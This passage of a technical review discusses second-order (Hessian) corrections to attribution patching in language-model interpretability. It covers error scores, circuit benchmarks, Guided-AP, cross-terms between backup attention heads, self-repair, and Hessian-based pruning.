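The earlier example of a rising attention weight also has a high score, about 4, but its corrected estimate is still far too low. A high score can therefore be a good reason to run an exact patch even when the correction is poor. The score fails when the slope and the curvature are both misleadingly small, or when the curvature is near zero at the clean run and grows along the patch.

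Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, so a randomly chosen estimate with an error above 50% has a higher score than one with a smaller error 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

At the threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more useful for identifying components with good estimates than those with bad ones.

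The AUC was above 0.97 without the quarter of components that had the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. An experimenter can sort components by patch size in advance, but has to run the exact patch to learn their true effects.

Correcting only flagged components gave mixed results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 91% of the full correction's gain. On three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by 10% to 30%. The median is a poor test of this approach, since most components keep their original estimates.

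### AtP* and GIM in the same tests

The paper compares one HVP with the two gradient-modifying methods described earlier, using 20 prompts on Pythia-410M. The table gives median errors.

| Method | Attention heads | Neuron inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One HVP | 1.0% | 11.7% |

GIM looks much worse than plain attribution patching by top-5 error, with a higher error in 12 of 13 model-task pairs. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46.2% of the five most important heads and GIM found 24.4%. This is partly because GIM has a different aim, which is to divide up joint effects.

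These tests also may not have used AtP* and GIM as designed. AtP* has no official code, so Zhang and Wang wrote their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes", which does not match the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues. The QK fix should not change the scores of head outputs, which this test patches. Zhang and Wang mention only one of GIM's three changes, the one to the softmax. The table is good evidence that second derivatives improve estimates for typical components, but weaker evidence about the relative merits of AtP* and GIM.

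### From better scores to circuits

More accurate component scores do not guarantee a better circuit, so Zhang and Wang tested the resulting circuits on MIB, a public benchmark for locating circuits. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, overwrites the others, and compares the remaining circuit with the full model at several circuit sizes. The table gives the distance between the two, where lower is better. First-order scores come from edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP-IG is its integrated-gradients version.

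| Model and task | First-order | EAP-IG | One HVP | Five-step HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.0352 | 0.0321 | 0.0245 | 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.0407 | 0.0192 | 0.0181 | 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.0857 | 0.0703 | 0.0597 | 0.0270 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.0445 | 0.0541 | 0.0509 | 0.0544 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.0705 | 0.0779 | 0.0924 | 0.0509 |
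| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 0.0368 | 0.0433 | 0.0238 | 0.0168 |

Five-step correction gave a closer match than first-order scores in five of the six rows, and one-step correction did so in four. Neither did so for Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task, where first-order scores gave the best circuit. Correction produced a worse circuit there even though it had improved the estimates of heads' separate effects, reducing the top-5 error from 16.53% to 9.07% with one HVP and to 6.58% with five steps.

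Missing cross-terms could produce this result, because the benchmark overwrites many edges at once, while each corrected score estimates the effect of overwriting one edge alone. But they can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG, which includes half of every cross-term for a quadratic metric, did no better here.

The results also depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. In another version of the paper, the correction barely changes the distance on GPT-2 small, which is 0.278 for first-order scores, 0.292 for one HVP and 0.265 for five steps. In that version, five-step correction raised the distance from 0.031 to 0.379 for Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect-object task. The table above has no Llama results and uses what Zhang and Wang call exact isolated-edge scores, so the two versions may differ in how the correction was calculated as well as in how the circuits were scored.

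### Most of the error in uncorrected neurons

Zhang and colleagues published another test in October 2026. Its first and last authors together wrote the paper discussed so far. The test compared methods on Gemma-2-9B neurons, and the timings given earlier come from it. The derivative methods corrected only 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. The error here is the summed absolute error divided by the summed absolute effects.

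| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% |
| One HVP | 1.321% | 1.758% | 1.029% |
| Five-step HVP | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.928% |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% |

On the indirect-object task, the second-order correction removed only a tenth of the error, but integrated gradients on the same 256 neurons removed little more. Integrated gradients gave the same result to three decimal places with four points as with eight. The correction, which used one Hessian-vector product, achieved about 95% of the improvement from integrated gradients on the indirect-object task, 99% on factual completion and 78% on subject–verb agreement.

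If integrated gradients recovered these 256 effects almost exactly, the remaining error comes from the 14,080 uncorrected neurons and makes up 89%, 96% and 66% of the original error on the three tasks. Unlike the plateau for attention heads, this one has an obvious cause. The second-order expansion was accurate for the neurons it was applied to, but choosing neurons by attribution score missed most of the error.

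Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, corrects the neurons that the derivative methods leave alone. It uses 256 exact patches per layer in the following way:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in total, and record how far each attribution score is from the exact effect.
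3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores, and use their exact effects.
4. Add the median error of the 64 sampled neurons to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

This works because errors within a prompt often share a sign. Depending on the task, at least three quarters of the neurons had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest scores, the final error on the indirect-object and agreement tasks was nearly double the error with no shift.

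A shared offset could come from curvature with the same sign in most neurons, or from rounding. Each exact effect is a difference from the same clean metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts all the effects by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements and the fit with the model's final readout in 64-bit precision. Guided-AP then reduced the error by 16.3%, 25.4% and 20.4% compared with running only exact patches for the same amount of time, close to the original 17.4%, 26.2% and 19.9%. Rounding in the readout is therefore not the main cause of the offset. The rest of the model still ran in 32-bit precision, so rounding in earlier layers could contribute. Computing exact self-curvatures for the 64 sampled neurons, which would take 64 HVPs per layer, would show how much of the offset comes from curvature.

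### Average effects of attention heads

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested self-curvature on heads, although they aimed to learn corrections that carry over between prompts. They estimated each head's self-curvature on 50 prompts, using eight random-sign probes per prompt. They then added half the average to the head's mean attribution score on 100 other prompts, without taking any exact measurements.

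| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | −33% | −8% |
| Factual completion | −46% | −46% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −12% | +1% |

The table shows the change in the error of the average effects. The correction reduced this error in five of the six cases, even though cross-terms add a lot of noise to probe estimates. Exact self-curvatures might reduce the error further.

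In the probe calculation, the second-order correction helped most on factual completion, the task where Zhang and Wang found the smallest gains for the leading heads. The two results are not directly comparable, because the probe calculation averaged over prompts and all heads, while Zhang and Wang's result covers only the top five. But the probe calculation used 32-bit precision throughout and the logit difference as its metric, and its success on factual prompts makes it less likely that such prompts are inherently unsuited to second-order correction.

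Zhang and colleagues also learned corrections from 1,600 exact measurements per model and task. These corrections covered only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they reduced the average error on factual completion by 75% and 79%, respectively. Exact measurements include third- and higher-order terms, which self-curvature omits. On the indirect-object task, the same approach raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 52%. The researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its attribution score was large, and its errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

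No other group appears to have published a replication of either paper. The most useful replication would first check that integrated gradients reproduce the exact effects, then repeat the factual-completion test on attention heads in 32-bit precision.

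## How large cross-terms are, and whether they predict joint effects

Tests on single components cannot show how large cross-terms are or how closely they match the interactions they estimate. One study has measured the size of cross-terms in a language model. No published study appears to have compared computed cross-terms with the measured interactions between the same pairs of components, so the evidence on their accuracy is indirect.

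### The size of a typical cross-term

Zhang and colleagues measured the root-sum-square of a head's cross-terms divided by the size of its self-curvature. This ratio determines how noisy random-sign probes are. On the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, its median was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

Each ratio combines a head's cross-terms with all its partners. If the cross-terms in a row were equally large, each would be 5.8/√31, or about 1.0 times the self-curvature, in the small group and 77.2/√1151, or about 2.3 times, in the full set.

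A joint estimate for two heads includes the whole cross-term but only half of each self-curvature. A cross-term 2.3 times the self-curvature is therefore more than four times as large as either head's own correction. Adding two separately corrected single-head estimates could leave out most of the second-order term.

A typical pair may have a smaller cross-term than this, though. If the 32 heads were a random sample and all cross-terms were about equally large, the ratio for the full set would be about 35, not 77. A few very large cross-terms in each row could explain the difference, since a sample of 32 heads would contain any particular partner only about 3% of the time. The 32 heads may also have been unrepresentative.

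The ratio can also be high because the self-curvature is close to zero, even if the cross-terms are small. It doesn't compare cross-terms with attribution scores, so it doesn't measure how much the cross-terms would change a joint estimate. The cross-terms are also squared, so their signs are lost. For 26 heads with cross-terms of 2.3 self-curvatures each, the 325 cross-terms would add up to about 740 self-curvatures if they all had the same sign, but typically only about 41 if their signs were random. The heads' own corrections add up to at most 13 self-curvatures, so the cross-terms would probably be the larger correction in either case.

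All of this describes curvature at the clean run. Overshoot or saturation could make the measured interactions much smaller or larger.

### The choice of contrasting prompt

Exact patching shows that the size of interactions depends heavily on the contrasting prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the effect of patching each head in the clean run with the effect of restoring it in the contrasting run. The difference is the head's interaction with everything that bypasses it.

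They then ranked the heads by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

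Head 9 of layer 9, the name mover from the first example, shows how large the difference can be. With unrelated names in the contrasting prompt, patching this head in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, but restoring it in the contrasting run raises the logit difference by 2.575. A cross-term measured with one kind of contrast is therefore weak evidence about the interactions under another.

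### Joint effects of name movers and their backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured joint effects for GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backup heads. They set the heads' outputs to zero, which is an overwrite patch with zero as the contrasting value. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
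|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add up within each group, but removing both groups does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect is close to the sum.

The drop from removing both groups exceeds the sum of the two group drops by 0.72. If pairwise interactions accounted for all of this excess, the 24 pairs of one name mover and one backup would have an average interaction of −0.03.

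However, pairs probably account for less than two-thirds of it. Removing one backup lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 without the name movers. Over eight backups, this increase totals about 0.45. The other 0.27 must come from interactions that involve at least two backups and a name mover, which cross-terms cannot represent. These interactions may arise because, without the name movers, the backups also compensate for one another.

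Pairwise interactions are nearly enough to identify the backup heads, though. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by how much the size of each head's effect grew after they removed the three name movers. This ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941. The AUC was 0.927 when they kept only the pairwise interactions with the name movers, and 0.603 when they ranked heads by their separate effects in the intact model.

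The interactions also depend on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The advantage was less clear outside this circuit. On eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads. Compared with choosing the ten at random, choosing them by the growth in their effects increased the damage by a factor of 6.70, averaged over model families. Using ordinary attribution scores increased it by a factor of 6.59. High attribution scores can therefore be enough to identify a damaging set, even if they don't predict its joint effect.

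### Other interactions between heads

The replacement value affects which heads act as backups. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used activations from the prompts with unrelated names instead of zeros, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were patched. But patching another backup, head 2 of layer 10, lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were patched, an interaction of −0.26.

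The interaction was much larger for head 7 of layer 10. Patching this head alone raised the logit difference by 1.25, but patching it after the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.27. The interaction between the head and the group of name movers was therefore −1.52.

Some of the measured interactions may not come from nonlinearity. The circuit has four S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and nine earlier heads that help detect the repetition. All 36 pairs with one head from each group interact, and the interactions range in size from 0.004 to 0.503. The earlier heads feed the S-inhibition heads, so overwriting an S-inhibition head blocks part of the earlier heads' effect, as in the linear chain. Measuring the same pairs with shift patches would show how much of the interaction remains.

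Other studies compare joint and summed effects for whole groups. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removed attention heads and selected MLP neurons separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.81 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the other models, the two differed by at most 0.36. The measurement has not been replicated, so it is only weak evidence that AlphaMed-8B's heads and neurons overlap more than those of the other models.

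*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. For one of three types of sycophancy, the effect of removing the top ten heads together was 0.963 times the sum of their separate effects. For the other two, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48. These ratios are hard to interpret if they are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the paper's single-head results are. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two identical small changes to the logits therefore have a joint effect twice the sum of their separate effects, even if the changes add exactly.

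The interaction between two components can also change with the state of the others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads, so each pair was tested against 256 backgrounds, or states of the other eight heads. It records the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy separately, because a pair may be synergistic in one background and redundant in another. The clean-run cross-term describes only the background in which the other eight heads are intact.

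### Detecting a dormant backup from the clean run

A backup that does nothing in the clean run might seem impossible to detect there. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and separate effect as an irrelevant component. In their example, the backup supplies whatever part of the main signal is missing. With gates that remove the main signal and the backup, the output is

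(1 − t_1) + t_1(1 − t_2) = 1 − t_1 t_2.

This is the earlier function in which either component alone is enough. Its cross-term and interaction are both −1. The proof covers only scores that use information about one component at a time, so it does not rule out detection with a cross-term.

The cross-term could still fail to detect a real backup. If the backup became active only after more than half of the main signal was gone, the mixed derivative at the clean run would be zero. Detection therefore depends on whether the backup responds gradually or suddenly.

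Gong and colleagues tested this by reducing the name movers' outputs in steps. At each step, they measured the average further drop from removing one backup completely.

| Name-mover output removed | Drop in logit difference | Further drop from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.142 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.185 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.226 | 0.104 |

The backups' effect grows almost linearly. Extrapolating from the first quarter of the removal predicts an increase of 0.060 at full removal, and the measured increase is 0.057. This suggests that a clean-run cross-term could detect these backups. However, the figures are averages over heads and prompts, so they could hide sudden changes at different points on different prompts.

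The same data allow a rough test of the second-order expansion for a joint patch. A parabola through the drops at 0%, 25% and 50% has an initial slope of 0.364, which would be the first-order estimate of the drop from removing all three name movers. Adding the quadratic term lowers the estimate to 0.204, much closer to the measured 0.226. The quadratic term combines the three heads' self-curvatures and cross-terms, so the test doesn't show how accurate the cross-terms are separately. The test is also easier than estimating the drop from the clean run alone, because it uses measurements up to halfway along the patch.

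Gradients taken before and after removing the name movers give stronger evidence. Ordinary attribution scores identified the backups with an AUC of 0.650. Scores recomputed without the name movers reached 0.767, and the increase between the two reached 0.911, close to the 0.941 from exact ablation. This increase is nearly the same as the difference between patched gradients described earlier, except that the researchers averaged the absolute scores over prompts before subtracting.

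The method fully ablated the name movers, so it does not test the clean-run Hessian. One Hessian-vector product per prompt would test it. Opening the three name movers' overwrite gates together gives, for each other head, the sum of its cross-terms with those three. If ranking heads by the size of this sum gave an AUC near 0.91, clean-run derivatives would be almost as useful as recomputed gradients for finding backups. An experimenter could also test the predicted sizes by computing every row of the Hessian for GPT-2 small and comparing the cross-terms with exact patches of all the pairs.

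### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary training text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair varied greatly between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes overcompensated.

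Self-repair does not always involve an interaction that a shift cross-term can measure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the metric and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the metric falls by only 0.3. This is linear, so attribution patching gives exactly −0.3, and the shift cross-term between the head and the neuron is zero. With overwrite patches, the cross-term and the interaction are both −0.7, for the same reason as in the linear chain.

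Rushing and Nanda found a mechanism of this kind, which they call anti-erasure. A small set of neurons cancels part of a head's contribution and cancels less when the head is missing. How much of this repair appears in the ordinary gradient depends on how close to linear the neurons' responses are.

They also found that the final normalization can repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Clean-run cross-terms include this coupling, but it is not the main reason backups become more important. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization divisors at their clean-run values, the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effects. Average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, and the AUC for finding backups rose to 0.983. Normalization therefore makes many unrelated heads appear slightly more important after an ablation, which can hide more specific interactions.

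When GPT-2's three name movers are ablated, the documented backups provide only about half of the compensation among the other heads. The name movers had directly added 2.52 to the logit difference. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16. Some of these 133, such as head 7 of layer 10, suppress names that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are missing. These suppressing heads are already active in the clean run, which should make their cross-terms easier to detect than those of a dormant backup.

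The Hydra effect is probably harder to predict from the clean run, because replacing a whole layer's output is a much larger patch than replacing one head's.

### Pruning

Researchers have used cross-terms for much longer in pruning, which removes parts of a network while trying to preserve its accuracy. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) estimated the increase in training loss from deleting a weight w_k as ½h_kk w_k², where h_kk is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This is half the self-curvature of a gate that takes the weight to zero. They dropped the first-order term because the slopes are close to zero at the end of training. They also dropped the off-diagonal second derivatives, which assumes that the increases in loss from deleting several weights add up.

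That assumption can fail badly. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and each has a second derivative of 1. The estimated increase in loss from deleting either weight is 0.5, so the estimate for deleting both is 1. The true increase is 1.9 if the mixed derivative is 0.9, and 0.1 if it is −0.9.

Hassibi and Stork (1993) kept the full Hessian in their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, and used it to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. In the example with a mixed derivative of 0.9, their method deletes one weight and raises the other to 1.9, which reduces the increase in loss from 0.5 to 0.095. Of the methods they compared, only theirs deleted the correct weights from a trained exclusive-or network in every case. These results show that off-diagonal entries can matter a great deal, but part of the benefit comes from adjusting the other weights, which activation patching does not do.

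In *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022) come closer to patching. They multiply each attention head by a mask, which works like an overwrite gate with zero as the contrasting value. They choose heads using only diagonal terms, then revise the choice using interactions within each layer. But they approximate the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, whose entry for two heads is the average product of their gradients over many examples. If a head's gradient is zero on every example, all its entries are zero, so a perfectly dormant backup would get an estimated cross-term of zero even if the true value were −1. The method also ignores interactions between layers, which would exclude many pairs of name movers and backups.

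### Training examples and images

Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if certain examples were removed from its training data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a second-order term that includes interactions between the removed examples. In linear models, for groups of different sizes and types, this term brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. This supports using pairwise terms to estimate the effects of joint changes, but linear models have much simpler loss functions than transformers.

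Second-order terms sometimes make little difference for image classifiers. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla et al., 2019) shows that, for ReLU networks with many classes, including the Hessian hardly changes an explanation when the network is very confident in its prediction.

The covariance formula for the final softmax explains why. In the earlier example of two patches that each add 0.5 to the answer's logit, the cross-term is −0.0625 when the answer's probability is 0.5 and −0.0025 when it is 0.99. Away from the kinks in a ReLU network, the final softmax is the only source of curvature. Transformers have other sources, so a confident prediction does not imply small cross-terms, especially when the metric is a logit difference.

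The clearest evidence that second derivatives improve joint predictions comes from the CIFAR-10 test by Torop and colleagues, in which many pixels changed at once. That improvement combines the contributions of self-curvature and cross-terms, and it applies to small changes around an image. *H-Sets* uses the Hessian only to find pixels that interact strongly with one another. A cross-term can be accurate enough to identify those pixels even when it misestimates the size of their joint effect.
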